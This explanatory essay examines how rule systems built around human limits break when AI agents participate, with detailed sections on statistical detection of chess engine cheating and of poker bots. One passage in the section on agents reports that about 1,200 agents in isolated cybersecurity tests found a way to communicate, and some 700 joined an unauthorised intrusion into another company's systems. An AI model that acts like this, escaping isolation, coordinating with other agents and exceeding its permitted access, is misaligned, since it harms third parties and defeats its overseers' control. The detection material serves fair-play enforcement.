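# How rule systems written for human participants break when AI agents enter them

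## What rules for people take for granted

Most institutions run on rules that people wrote for other people. A library lends books for three weeks, an examination board makes candidates work alone, and a council gives each household one parking permit. Some participants in such procedures are now AI agents, which are AI software that chooses and carries out actions, with or without a person approving each one. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) lists market research, product prototypes, household purchases and travel arrangements among the jobs for which developers have built agents. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A "bot" is any account or participant that software runs, from a fixed script to an AI agent.

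When software replaces a human participant, a rule can stop serving its purpose even though its wording stays the same and everybody obeys it. A rule system consists of written rules and the means of applying them. It has four functions: admitting participants, setting permitted conduct, finding out what participants did, and punishing breaches. In an examination hall, for example, someone checks identity cards at the door, the regulations forbid notes and talking, an invigilator walks between the desks, and a cheat gets a mark of zero. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found that communities sustain cooperation with a similar set of rules, covering membership, monitoring, sanctions and the settling of conflicts (summarised in Törnberg, 2026, *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*).

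### The hidden assumption

One invigilator can watch two hundred candidates because a candidate who wants help has to turn her head, whisper or unfold a piece of paper. No regulation requires candidates to cheat visibly, because they always have. That cheating is visible is a hidden assumption, a fact about human participants that a rule depends on but does not state. Drafters leave such facts out because they have always been true. When a participant arrives for whom the fact is false, the rule stays in force but no longer serves its goal.

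The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed that law also depends on facts about human beings. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagined people with shells like giant land crabs who drew their food from the air. For them, the rules against violence and theft that any legal system now needs would lose their point. He also remarked that legal life depends on human bodies changing slowly enough for us to recognise one another over the years. In the chapter *Laws and Morals* of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he listed five such facts: people are vulnerable, roughly equal in power ("Even the strongest must sleep at times"), only somewhat altruistic, short of resources, and weak in foresight and will. Hart's land crabs were imaginary, but a procedure that runs through a website already involves no bodies, and these facts held there only because the users were people.

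*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, points out that narrow permissions, separation of duties and audit trails carry over from the management of staff. Practices that relied on the worker being human do not carry over, because agents act faster than a supervisor can step in, their identities are temporary, and the threat of dismissal does not deter them.

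Six human limits do most of the hidden work:

1. Limited skill. A pub quiz is a contest because no team knows everything. Chess and esports lean on the same fact.
2. One identity per person. A shop can offer one free sample per customer because the assistant remembers a face. Online poker and online marketplaces have only accounts to remember.
3. Slow reactions. A shopkeeper who puts the wrong price in the window can correct it at lunchtime and lose a few sales. On financial exchanges a great deal can happen before lunch.
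4. Costly effort. A politician's office can answer every letter because few people sit down to write one. Academic submission has long relied on the labour of writing a paper.
5. Having intentions. The law of theft separates the guest who takes the wrong coat by mistake from the guest who means to keep it.
6. Having something to lose. A library fine works on a reader who wants to borrow again next week.

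Intentions and something to lose count as limits because a human participant cannot set them aside, even though a person is hardly worse off for having them. Lawmakers have started to make one of these assumptions explicit. Kolt notes that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act refer to AI models engaging in conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. Lawmakers presumably included that condition because the definitions of those crimes presuppose a human offender.

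### Forty garden plots

Suppose a town gives away forty garden plots each spring. Booking opens on the council's website at nine o'clock on the first Monday in March. Any resident may choose one plot from a map, first come, first served, but may not book it in order to pass it on. A clerk reads through the list afterwards, and anyone who broke the rules may not book the following year. For twenty years, about sixty people have tried to book at nine each year, forty have got a plot, and most of those forty have gardened it.

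Then some residents start to use agents. The council has always published its soil tests and a shade map, but hardly anyone could combine them, so the good plots went to people more or less by luck. An agent combines them easily, so the households with agents get the good plots every year. The rules relied on people's limited skill, but these households haven't broken any of them. They don't break a rule by applying quickly either. A person needs a minute or two to fill in the form, so "first come" used to favor residents who cared enough to be at their desks at nine. An agent needs about a second, so the order of the list now depends on software and internet connections.

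I would guess the clerk would say that effort matters more than either, because it determined how many people applied. The plots needed no fee because having to remember the date and fill in the form kept away anyone who only vaguely liked the idea of a garden. Once agents apply for such people, the clerk has two thousand applications for forty plots and can't easily tell which ones come from the sixty people who would have dug.

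The other limits are on what the clerk can find out and do. She enforced "one plot per resident" by looking for repeated names and addresses. A greedy resident might once have borrowed a brother's name, but was unlikely to come up with forty names, each with its own email account and a plausible street. Software can produce them in an afternoon. The ban on booking a plot to pass it on depends on the applicant's intent. Suppose a man told his agent in January to pick up anything free that the household might use, and the agent booked a plot and later offered it to a neighbour in exchange for firewood. The man wasn't thinking about gardens when the agent made the booking, and the clerk has no established way to find out what the agent intended. The penalty of losing next year's booking hurts a gardener, but it has no effect on an account that its owner will discard by April, unless the clerk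 can trace the account to a principal who minds.

### Cheats, loopholes and bad targets

Other things go wrong with rules, and it is easy to blame agents for them.

People break rules too. Muthoo and Shepsle (2017), in *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*, represent a situation as a tree of every move the players could physically make. An institution is the tree that remains after its rules have cut off some branches, and a player who takes a cut branch anyway has broken the rules. In one of their cases, Thomas Reed, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, counted silent members as present in 1890 to reach a quorum. He knew the rules gave him no such power, but his majority backed him. Reed broke the rules without any change in the kind of participant they were written for. When such a change makes a hidden assumption fail, it can happen in two ways. A branch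 may appear that nobody cut because no person could reach it, such as booking within a second. Or the branch may have been cut long ago, but the means of noticing someone on it worked only for people. The forty invented residents are an example of the second kind, because they are cheating and the clerk's way of catching cheats has failed.

A loophole is a gap that people could use too. If the garden rules do not say that a resident must be an adult, a father of five can book six plots, one for himself and one for each child. A more careful drafter would have prevented this. It is harder to call a gap a loophole when it was always there but was too tedious for anyone to bother using, because the drafter was then relying on that tedium, knowingly or not.

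A badly chosen target is a fault in what the institution rewards. Törnberg cites research on organisations in which rewards for measurable work crowd out less visible contributions. If the town gave a prize for the heaviest marrow, it would get mostly marrows, whether people or agents did the planting. A rough test for both loopholes and badly chosen targets is to put people back in the agents' places, with ordinary time and patience, and see whether the problem remains. If it goes away, the rule had a hidden assumption.

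### What the words leave open

Hart also gave the best-known example of a rule meeting something its drafters did not foresee. A rule that forbids vehicles in the park plainly covers a car. It is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car, so someone has to decide. Hart called the settled cases the core and the debatable ones the penumbra. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, another chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he gave two reasons why better drafting cannot eliminate the debatable cases. Drafters do not know what the future will bring, so they have not fully settled what they want. For example, nobody has to choose between a child's pleasure and a quiet park until a child arrives with an electric toy car.

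The second reason applies to the garden plots. The town may have chosen "first come, first served" to reward keenness, or just because it was an easy way to distribute forty plots. The council never had to say which, because the rule did a bit of both when people submitted the applications themselves.

Hart's American opponent Lon Fuller replied with a harder case, in which a group of patriots wants to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, distinguishes this problem from two kinds of vagueness. Some words are vague at edges that a drafter can foresee, as "after dark" is at dusk in a rule about headlights. Even a precise word can become vague when something wholly unexpected appears, which the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called open texture. Schauer reads Fuller's truck as a third kind of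 problem, in which the rule clearly applies because a truck is a vehicle, but following it gives a silly result.

Agents do raise questions about wording, such as whether a resident "books" a plot if her software does it while she sleeps. But the worse failures occur when a rule lets through conduct that defeats its purpose, as the booking rule does. Fuller's truck is the opposite case, because the rule catches something that its purpose gives no reason to exclude. A judge can settle that case with one ruling. If the council rules that a resident must fill in the form herself, it has settled the wording, but the clerk still cannot tell whether she or her software filled it in.

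### Protection that nobody enacted

The rules never included what the clerk has lost. Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, gives the clearest account of such losses. He follows the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig in treating law, prices, social norms and physical or technical obstacles as restraints that make conduct harder or less appealing. Some obstacles are deliberate, like a fence, while others are by-products of the state of technology. Surden calls the second kind latent structural constraints.

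One of his examples is court records, which were open to the public and contained social security numbers and financial details. Anyone who wanted those details had to travel to the records office, ask a clerk for large files and read through thousands of pages. Few people bothered, so the information was safe enough without a law to protect it. Then courts put searchable documents on public websites, which removed this practical protection even though no legislature had repealed anything.

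Surden draws two conclusions that apply well beyond privacy. First, the lack of a law does not show that society chose to leave an interest unprotected, since nobody had reason to consider the question while a practical obstacle protected it. Second, that protection tends to disappear suddenly. A speed limit only threatens drivers with a penalty, and some speed anyway, but a latent obstacle stops nearly everyone, so there is often no other protection in place when a new technology makes the activity easier. Surden advises policymakers to ask early which activities a technology makes easier, and then which interests had depended on the difficulty of those activities.

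He also acknowledges that the obstacles were crude and stopped harmless conduct along with the harmful kind. Paper files slowed down historians as much as snoops. When plots had to be booked at nine on a Monday, a nurse on the early shift couldn't book one, but an agent could do it for her. A council that recreated the old obstacle exactly would be knowingly shutting her out again.

Surden's account fits limits on skill, speed and effort, and the difficulty of keeping up a false identity, because all of these can be described as obstacles to acting. It fits intentions and having something to lose less well, because neither is an obstacle. A rule system uses a person's intentions to judge her, and it can punish her because she has something to lose.

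### From tool to agent

Someone who snoops through public records with a search engine is better equipped than someone searching in the records office, but both are people. With agents, it can be unclear whether a person is taking part at all. A resident applying for a garden plot may be involved to very different degrees. She might fill in the form herself, with her browser supplying only her address. An agent might choose the plot and complete the form, then wait for her to press "confirm". Or she might tell an agent in January to sort out the garden and learn in March that it has obtained a plot for her.

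Kolt describes a start-up founder whose agents scrape websites, search patents and write forecasts for investors with nobody overseeing them after the first instructions. Törnberg recounts a more extreme case, in which agents did things their principal had not wanted. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests found a way to communicate. Roughly 700 of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

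Many rules hold participants responsible for what they do with their computers and prohibit automated accounts, because their drafters knew software only as equipment or as bots. A resident who has an AI agent fill in the council's form to book a plot, then presses "confirm" herself, satisfies both provisions. It seems right to say that she booked the plot if she read the form first, but wrong if she pressed the button forty times without paying attention. The council's records show the same click in both cases.

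*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 documented incidents with deployed systems into twelve kinds of failure. Every kind occurred at both levels of autonomy that the study compared, though its form, its reach and the chance of undoing it differed. Some of the incidents were failures that an approval step would have missed. The collection cannot show how often approval works, because successes go unreported, but it is enough to make an approval click poor proof that a person was in charge. People can also change how much they leave to an agent over time. A resident may type her first application herself, approve the next few, and then let the agent handle the rest alone, all under one account name.

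## Chess: proving outside help from the moves alone

A chess engine is a program that evaluates positions and ranks the possible moves. A player who follows its advice still moves the pieces herself, so her scoresheet looks the same as if she had found the moves alone. Chess officials therefore face the same difficulty as the council clerk with her record of clicks. An engine only advises, so it is not an agent, but it lets a player overcome limited skill, one of the human limits that rules rely on.

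Outside the few events that permit engines, players may not take advice during a game. The International Chess Federation (FIDE)'s *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) treat the deliberate use of electronic devices or other sources of information as cheating, and a note mentions books, coaches and spectators. The ban needed little policing against those sources. Players had little to gain from advice, because spectators were seldom much better than they were, and hardly anyone alive was much better than the players at a top tournament. Even a stronger friend had to communicate the move across a quiet room in front of the opponent and the arbiter (the referee), and somebody would probably notice.

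Chess engines are much stronger than any human player, which makes their advice worth having. Chess measures strength with Elo ratings, in which only the gap between two players matters. A player rated D points above her opponent can expect to score a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the points, or about 75% for a lead of 200. Kenneth Regan's *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* (2024) put the engine Stockfish 16 at 3544, at a time when Magnus Carlsen was the only person above 2800. With a lead of 700 points, an engine can expect to score about 98%. Players can download such a program to a phone, as the economics consultancy Oxera explains in *Computer move?*. TIME describes players caught with phones in bathrooms, as well as an accomplice who signalled squares on the board by standing behind different chairs.

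When nobody sees a phone or an accomplice, the only evidence that a chess player had outside help is the quality of the moves. Officials then have to decide how well that particular player could plausibly have played alone.

### Counting agreements with an engine

Regan teaches at the University at Buffalo and is an international master. He began studying cheating in chess in 2006, when people suspected the Russian champion Vladimir Kramnik of it because he went to the bathroom many times during a game. According to TIME, Regan found that Kramnik's moves resembled an engine's, but not closely enough to justify the accusation. He introduced his detection program in 2011, and FIDE now pays him to monitor tournaments.

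Regan starts with how often players choose the move that an engine ranks first. In *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, an article for arbiters, he puts the expected rate at 39% for a player rated 1400 and 61% for one rated 2800. The range is narrow partly because some positions have a forced or obvious move that almost everybody finds. If a fifth of positions are like that, the rates for the rest range from almost 25% to just over 50%, so even elite players disagree with the engine on nearly half of the harder moves.

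At a rating near 2100, the expected rate is 50%, so playing 100 moves is like tossing a fair coin 100 times. The most likely result is 50 heads. The standard deviation, which measures how widely results scatter, is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5.

Regan's screening test puts every player on this coin scale. It counts how often a player agreed with the engine and measures the average value she lost when she disagreed. It then compares both with what is normal for her rating and converts the result to a score with an expected value of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. With a fast server, an arbiter can have the scores within an hour after the games end. An honest player has about a 1 in 750 chance of reaching 65 and a 1 in 30,000 chance of reaching 70. Regan calls 65 an amber alert and 75 a red one.

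The test also guards against bias in the accuser. A player who checks a lost game with an engine will see the engine's first choice change as it searches, and may count a match if the opponent's move ranked first at any point. The player may also select the stretch of moves that matched best. Regan runs the engine the same way each time and by default counts everything from turn 9 to turn 60. He suggests that an arbiter might dismiss a complaint if the score is under 60, unless there is more specific evidence.

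A high screening score is only a reason to look further. In 2023, Regan's screening gave a score of 75 to a player rated in the 1400s who had won just four points from nine games, which would be a poor result for someone with outside help.

### A probability for every move

The screening test doesn't adjust for how difficult the positions were. A player whose opponents kept giving her obvious captures will often match the engine without playing unusually well. Regan's full test, which takes hours of computing for each game, corrects for this by estimating how likely a player of a given rating was to choose each available move.

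An engine first values the moves in a position. Write δ for the amount by which a move is worse than the best one, p₁ for the probability that the player chooses the best move, and p for the probability that she chooses the worse one. Regan links them by

p = p₁^R, where R = exp((δ/s)^c).

The numbers s ("sensitivity") and c ("consistency") describe the player. A player with a low s notices small differences between moves, and a player with a high c avoids large mistakes. A third number handles moves of equal value. Regan fitted these numbers to in-person games from 2010 to 2019 to get typical values for each Elo rating (Regan, 2023, *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*). The model contains no other information about chess, not even how the pieces move.

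Suppose a position has three sensible moves, and for a certain player R is 2 for the second-best move and 4 for the third. The probabilities must add up to 1, so p₁ + p₁² + p₁⁴ = 1, and p₁ is about 0.57. The model predicts that the player will choose the best move 57% of the time, the second 32% and the third 11%. For a stronger player, R might be 3 and 9, and the figures become 67%, 30% and 3%. If every alternative loses a rook, R is very large for all of them, and the model predicts that even a weak player will find the best move.

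The expected number of matches is the sum of p₁ over all her moves. The z-score is the actual number minus the expected number, divided by the standard deviation. For example, in a nine-game tournament with 200 moves that count, an expected 110 matches and a standard deviation of 7, a player with 131 matches would have a z-score of 3. She would need 145 matches for a z-score of 5.

Regan calculates three z-scores and combines them into one:

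- Move-matching counts agreements with the engine's first choice.
- Equal-top value also accepts moves that tie for first, because 8 to 10% of positions have more than one best move.
- Average scaled difference measures how much value the player's moves lost.

The simple calculation treats moves as independent, but they are not. Regan allows for this by widening the standard deviation, based on millions of trials on samples of real games.

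He reports that the full test most often shows that the positions were more clear-cut than usual. The z-score then often falls into the normal range, even for a player who scored above 65 at screening.

Regan can also run the model in reverse to estimate a player's rating from their moves, but a single tournament gives only a rough estimate. World champions Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal tied for first at Montreal in 1979, with official ratings of 2705 and 2615. From their 18 games each, the model estimated Karpov's play at 2625, give or take 155 points, and Tal's at 2730, give or take 185.

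### What FIDE treats as proof

Under the regulations FIDE applied from 18 November 2024, a z-score above 5.00 in over-the-board play, or above 4.25 online, creates a presumption of cheating. If FIDE's Fair Play Commission then opens proceedings, the player has to prove her innocence. A score of 2.50 or more can support other evidence, such as a hidden phone. FIDE had approved only Regan's method for these calculations.

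This gives statistics more weight than FIDE had given them in practice. Its managing director told TIME in 2022 that FIDE had never punished a player for cheating on statistical evidence alone. The reversed burden of proof is also hard on an innocent player, who can look for a fault in the calculation, such as an out-of-date rating, but can hardly produce evidence that nobody advised her. Regan's method had not been formally peer reviewed when TIME wrote about it, though the statistician Richard L. Smith of the University of North Carolina called it sound and fairly conservative.

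A z-score gives the chance that an honest player would do so well, but a tribunal needs the chance that a player who did so well was honest. That depends on the base rate, which is the share of all players who cheat, and on the share of cheats whose scores pass the threshold. Regan puts the base rate at about 1 in 50 online and between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 over the board. Nobody knows what share of cheats pass the threshold, so this section assumes half.

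About 1 honest player in 32,000 will score above a threshold of 4. In a pool of a million online players, a test with that threshold flags 10,000 of the 20,000 cheats and about 31 of the 980,000 honest players. The odds that a flagged player is a cheat are therefore roughly 320 to 1. Over the board, with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a million players include only 100 cheats. The test flags 50 of them and about 32 honest players, so the same score gives odds of about 1.6 to 1.

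In general, the odds of cheating after the test are the odds before it, multiplied by the share of cheats it flags and divided by the share of honest players it flags. With half the cheats flagged in every case, the results are:

| z-score at least | Honest players who reach it | Odds of cheating online (1 in 50) | Over the board (1 in 5,000) | Over the board (1 in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
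| 2.50 | 1 in 160 | 1.6 to 1 | 1 to 62 | 1 to 124 |
| 4.00 | 1 in 32,000 | 320 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 4.25 | 1 in 94,000 | 950 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 5.00 | 1 in 3.5 million | 36,000 to 1 | 350 to 1 | 170 to 1 |

FIDE's estimate for 4.25 online is about 1,000 to 1, close to the 950 here. FIDE bases its target on the standard of proof at the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which hears appeals from sports bodies and usually requires "comfortable satisfaction" that an offence took place. FIDE and Regan take that to mean 99 to 99.9% confidence, or odds between about 100 and 1,000 to 1. A score of 4.25 would fall well short of that over the board, so the threshold there is higher.

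The over-the-board figures depend on the share of cheats the test flags. If it flags one cheat in ten at 5.00 instead of one in two, the odds drop to between 35 and 70 to 1, which is below 99%. Regan argued in his lecture that this share makes no difference, because a less sensitive test would also give fewer high scores to brilliant honest players. But he has tuned the z-score so that a fixed fraction of honest players passes each threshold. A test that misses more cheats at 5.00 still flags 1 honest player in 3.5 million, so each flag is weaker evidence.

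### Innocent outliers

Regan counts about 100,000 player performances a year in notable events, where a performance is one player in one event with at least some of the games preserved. Even if all of them were honest, about 620 a year would score above 2.50, about three a year would score above 4, and one would score above 5.00 about once every 35 years.

The 620 matter because of how FIDE uses 2.50. A score of 2.7 is much stronger evidence if an arbiter found a phone on the player before asking for the test than if someone picked out the highest score in a 500-player tournament and then looked for odd behaviour to go with it. A tournament that size should contain about three honest players above 2.50, and at least one of them will probably have gone to the bathroom often enough to look suspicious. Players who enter many events also face the test more often. Regan compares a player who enters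 25 events a year to an athlete who takes 25 drug tests.

The number of wrong decisions also depends on the number of cases. Regan's preferred standard of 99.5% confidence allows one wrong decision in 200. If ten cases a year reach judgment, that is one mistake in twenty years. He estimates that online chess has more than 10,000 cases a year, so the same standard would allow more than 50 mistakes a year there.

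All these figures assume that honest scores follow the bell curve far into its tail. Oxera cites a 2015 study by Barnes and Hernandez-Castro that gives some reason to doubt this. They analysed 120,000 games from before 2005, when hardly any player could have had access to a strong enough engine, and found that Regan's system would have marked at least 92 players as suspicious. At the 4.5 threshold Oxera describes, chance alone should have flagged about one. Either the researchers applied a cruder test than Regan's present one, or honest play produces extreme results more often than the curve predicts. Regan's trials on real games are meant to rule out the second explanation, but they cannot contain many examples of a result expected once in millions of performances.

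### One good hint per game

A cheater can also stay below the threshold by taking help less often. TIME reports Regan's rule of thumb that he can catch someone who takes help three times a game over nine games. Someone who takes it only once or twice a game may escape detection.

Suppose the player in the 200-move tournament consults the engine only at difficult moments, where she would have found its move 30% of the time. If she does so once per game, she replaces nine of her own moves and adds about six matches with the engine's choices, which is less than one standard deviation. If she does so three times per game, she adds about 19 matches, or 2.7 standard deviations, even before the other two measures are considered. She can hide further by playing the engine's fourth or fifth choice, as the Russian grandmaster Evgeny Gleizerov pointed out. The American grandmaster Fabiano Caruana said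 he knew of a cheat whom Regan's test had missed, and Regan conceded that the test is "not so sensitive".

The strongest players need the least help. Oxera observes that a game between them may have only one or two positions where a player struggles to judge the candidate moves. The test is therefore weakest at the level where titles and prize money are at stake.

That weakness left the chess world unable to settle an accusation in September 2022. Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American, beat Carlsen in St. Louis, and Carlsen then quit the tournament and implied online that Niemann had cheated. Niemann admitted to cheating in online games when he was 12 and 16, but said he had not done so since. The organisers tightened security and found nothing on him. Regan found that Niemann's recent play was within the normal range for his rating, but told TIME that he was not exonerating him. A win with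 a single well-timed hint would produce a normal score, just as an honest win would.

Chess.com then published a report alleging that Niemann had cheated in more than a hundred online games, citing Regan's support in some instances. Regan largely endorsed the report, but it provided little evidence about the game in St. Louis, because cheating is much more common online and the evidence for it is different. Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for $100 million, also citing Regan. The parties settled in August 2023.

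The test can also make honest players look suspicious when their ratings lag behind their skill, because it compares them with weaker players. Children improve fast, and many trained through the pandemic while official ratings stood still. Regan corrects for this by adding points for each month since a young player's rating was last accurate, about 15 for teenagers and 25 for children under 12. In large open tournaments, he often adjusts the ratings of more than half the players. He describes this as running a more accurate rating system "from the back of an envelope".

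Testing more games makes an outdated rating a bigger problem. Based on Regan's agreement rates, a rating that is 100 points too low understates the expected matches by about 1.6 per 100 moves. Over nine games, the error is three matches, less than half a standard deviation. Over 300 games, which a regular player in online prize events can reach in half a year, the error grows to about 105 matches, while the standard deviation is only about 40. An honest player would then score 2.6 standard deviations above expectation purely because her rating was out of date.

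### Searches, cameras and closed accounts

Tournament organisers can avoid some of this mathematics by looking for the device. FIDE's regulations prohibit bringing a phone or smart glasses into the playing hall and refusing a search, so an arbiter who finds a phone does not need to show that the player used it. This partly restores the old situation, in which help had to reach a player visibly. Oxera describes organisers returning to face-to-face tournaments with physical searches and accepting the cost.

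Online organisers must rely on cameras, microphones and shared screens. FIDE lets arbiters penalise a player who switches one off, but does not treat that alone as cheating. Since September 2025, Chess.com has required its monitoring software, Proctor, for everyone in Titled Tuesday, its regular prize event for players with official titles. Chess.com's *Fair Play Update* for September 2025 lists more than 400 players in each edition. The company closed 24 titled players' accounts that month, mostly for cheating outside the prize events, and credits Proctor with deterring cheating in those events. Closures would also come mostly from outside the prize events if the remaining cheats in them had become harder to catch.

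The figures for ordinary play are much larger. Chess.com's *Fair Play Update* for January 2026 lists 152,000 accounts closed for fair play violations, or 0.52% of active users, after more than 1.2 million reports. The March 2026 update lists 130,000 closures, including 18 accounts held by titled players. The January share is close to 1 in 200, the low end of Regan's range for online chess, but it counts only players Chess.com caught that month. With a base rate of 1 in 200, the odds at a z-score of 4.25 fall from 950 to 1 to about 235 to 1, still a probability above 99%.

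Chess.com makes these decisions with its own unpublished system rather than Regan's test. The system can also draw on the time between moves and on whether a player switched to another window. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often it is wrong. According to *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*, the company closed about 314,000 accounts in the first three months of 2025, reviewed about 28,000 appeals and granted 0.2% of them, or roughly 56. The low rate could mean that the system is very accurate, or that Chess.com's own reviewers, who decide the appeals, rarely overturn their colleagues.

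Results alone can be a misleading guide to who is cheating. Over a year of Titled Tuesdays, Chess.com identified 674 players who had done better than expected at least once and 3,666 who never had. *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday* reports that the company later closed the accounts of 3.6% of the first group for cheating in the event, compared with 0.7% of the second, or about 24 and 26 players. Players in the first group were about five times as likely to have their accounts closed, yet more than half of those caught had never done better than expected.

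### The cost of suspicion

Players can still publish suspicions they cannot prove. FIDE's regulations let a player report a suspicion privately to an arbiter, but make it an offence to accuse someone without reasonable grounds. They also treat a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it rests only on the assumption that someone is playing above their rating.

Kramnik, whose own bathroom visits had drawn Regan into the subject, became the most prominent accuser. In November 2025 FIDE's management board filed a complaint about public statements he had made since September 2023 about several players, including the grandmasters David Navara and Daniel Naroditsky. Naroditsky, an American known for his teaching videos, denied cheating. In a livestream he described the effect of the accusations: "if I start doing well, people assume the worst of intentions." He died in October 2025, aged 29. A toxicology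 report attributed his death to an abnormal heartbeat caused by an accidental overdose, according to ABC News' *Chess federation suspends former world champion who accused Naroditsky of cheating* (2026).

FIDE's Ethics and Disciplinary Commission announced its decision on 3 July 2026. It found Kramnik responsible for false or unjustified public accusations, bullying, psychological abuse and failing to cooperate with an investigation, among other breaches. It dismissed several charges, including dishonesty and harm to FIDE's reputation. The commission banned him from FIDE competitions and official roles for two years, with the second year suspended, and ordered 12 months of unpaid service to the chess community.

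The sanction concerned the way Kramnik had publicly linked named players to cheating. The commission did not rule on whether his statistical method works. He had not fully disclosed it, so FIDE said that the evidence did not allow a definitive assessment. The objection to his public accusations would hold even if the method were sound, because anyone who examines enough players will find some honest ones with improbable results, and those players have no good way to clear themselves.

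Kramnik told the Associated Press that he would appeal, and wrote on social media that "this unlawful verdict will ultimately be overturned". He called Naroditsky's death a tragedy and said a cynical campaign had tried to link him to it without any factual basis. He had already sued FIDE in a Swiss civil court in December 2025, as Schulz (2025) reported in *Kramnik files lawsuit against FIDE*. In September 2026 he said he had filed a claim in Lausanne for about $675,000 in damages, according to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2026) in *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE*. CAS set the hearing of his appeal against the ban for 4 December 2026, and news outlets had reported no ruling by the next day.

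## Poker: telling software-run accounts from people

Unlike a chess arbiter, the staff of an online poker site can't see who is playing. They can use only an account name, some payment details and a stream of clicks to work out whether the player is a person.

Poker players bet on cards that their opponents cannot see, called hole cards. The bets form a pot, which goes to the player with the best cards, or to the last player left if everyone else folds (gives up). The site keeps a small share of the pot, called the rake.

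Card rooms have an old rule, "one player to a hand", which forbids advice during play, and they assume that each seat holds one person. Casinos hardly have to enforce either, because nobody can sit in two chairs, and opponents with money at stake can see anyone who shows his cards to a neighbour. Online operators copied both ideas into their terms. The network iPoker, for example, reserves each account for its registered holder and prohibits bots, according to GosuGamers' *iPoker releases additional statement to players regarding bot inquiries*. But online, no physical seat limits a person to one account, and opponents can't see whether a player is getting advice.

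### Bots, assistance and shared cards

A bot can play an account with no person involved. With real-time assistance (RTA), a person clicks the buttons but software advises on the hand in progress. One operator can also run several accounts at the same table and share hole cards among them.

Suppose a player needs one more heart to complete a strong hand. She can see five cards, four of them hearts, so nine of the 47 cards she can't see are hearts, and the next card will be one 19% of the time. If four other accounts at the table show her their hole cards and none is a heart, the chance rises to nine in 39, or 23%. If they hold four hearts between them, the chance is five in 39, or 13%. The one honest opponent at the table still bets as if the chance were 19%. Friends could always share cards by telephone, but they had to find each other, stay awake at the same time and split the money.

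Software took longer to beat professionals at poker than at chess, because a poker program has to guess at hidden cards and bluff. In Bloomberg's 2024 podcast *The Geniuses Who Invented the World's Best Poker Bots*, the reporter Kit Chellel recalls that the best university bots used to be "a bit of a laughingstock". That changed in January 2017, when Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em. In 2019 their program Pluribus, built with Facebook, beat professionals at six-player tables, which are common online.

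Players measure winnings in big blinds. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. Libratus won 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands and Pluribus won about 5, both without seeing their opponents' cards.

### Why winnings don't expose a bot

A win rate of 5 is excellent, but luck hides it for a very long time. In no-limit hold'em, a player's result over 100 hands typically has a standard deviation near 100 big blinds. After n blocks of 100 hands, the standard error of her average, which measures how far luck is likely to have shifted it, is 100/√n. For a win rate of 5 to stand two standard errors above zero,

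5 = 2 × 100/√n, so √n = 40 and n = 1,600.

That is 160,000 hands. The number is inversely proportional to the square of the win rate, so a player who wins 2.5 needs 640,000. Even after 160,000 hands, a player whose true rate is 5 has only an even chance of being above the line. The test needs 360,000 hands per player to catch about 84% of such players.

At 300 hands an hour across several tables, a person needs about 530 hours to play 160,000 hands, which a bot running nonstop can finish in 22 days. But if an operator spreads those hands over 20 accounts, each account has only 8,000. The standard error is then about 11 big blinds per 100 hands, which is too large to distinguish a win rate of 5 from zero.

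Pluribus's win rate was also hard to distinguish from luck. Over its 10,000 hands against professionals, a standard deviation of 100 big blinds per 100 hands would leave a standard error of 10, twice the win rate. The researchers reduced the error to about 2.5 by subtracting an estimate of the luck in each hand.

Even a longer record would not show whether software runs an account, because good human players also win at 5 big blinds per 100 hands. About one break-even player in 44 will pass the two-standard-error line by luck alone. As in chess, the base rate of software-run accounts then determines how many of the flagged accounts are innocent.

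Winnings do expose cheats who win fast enough. A win rate of 50 is two standard errors above zero after only 1,600 hands. Card Player's *Online Poker Site GGPoker Outlines Superuser Breach* reports that a forum user raised the alarm about the account "Moneytaker69" because of its abnormal win rate. The account's owner had obtained data from GGPoker's software that let him estimate his chance of winning. A bot can be profitable at a much lower win rate.

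### What sites examine instead

The result of a hand is mostly luck, so investigators look at how the account behaved. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) describes one such effort, called Project BOT. Its team of two or three consultants and one or two internal experts used records of each action and what the player could see at the time, along with IP addresses, hardware fingerprints, and statistics on clicks and timing. Early results were promising, but the project ended before completion because nobody could predict how well the finished product would work.

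Timing is the simplest of these signals. People take longer over hard decisions, and they get tired. According to European Business Magazine, early checks flagged accounts that responded with inhuman consistency, but these checks caught only the crudest bots. Long hours are also suspicious, though an account can be active all night because several people are sharing it, and sharing breaks a different rule.

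Shared devices and addresses can connect accounts that look unrelated. Guidance in the British Gambling Commission's *RTS 11* suggests investigating players who often share a table, players who do so from the same address, and "chip dumping", which means losing chips to another account on purpose. Honest players, such as brothers who live together, will trigger some of these checks. Unlike any opponent, the operator has a record of everybody's hole cards, so it can see if one account keeps folding good hands whenever a particular player holds better ones.

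An investigator can also measure an account's playing habits from far fewer hands than its win rate requires. If an account raises with a quarter of its starting hands, 2,500 hands are enough to measure that figure to within about two percentage points, while its win rate would still have a standard error of 20 big blinds. She can compare many such habits across accounts, and copies of one program should agree on most of them. Once she has linked the 20 accounts from the earlier example, she can also pool their hands to recover the full sample of 160,000.

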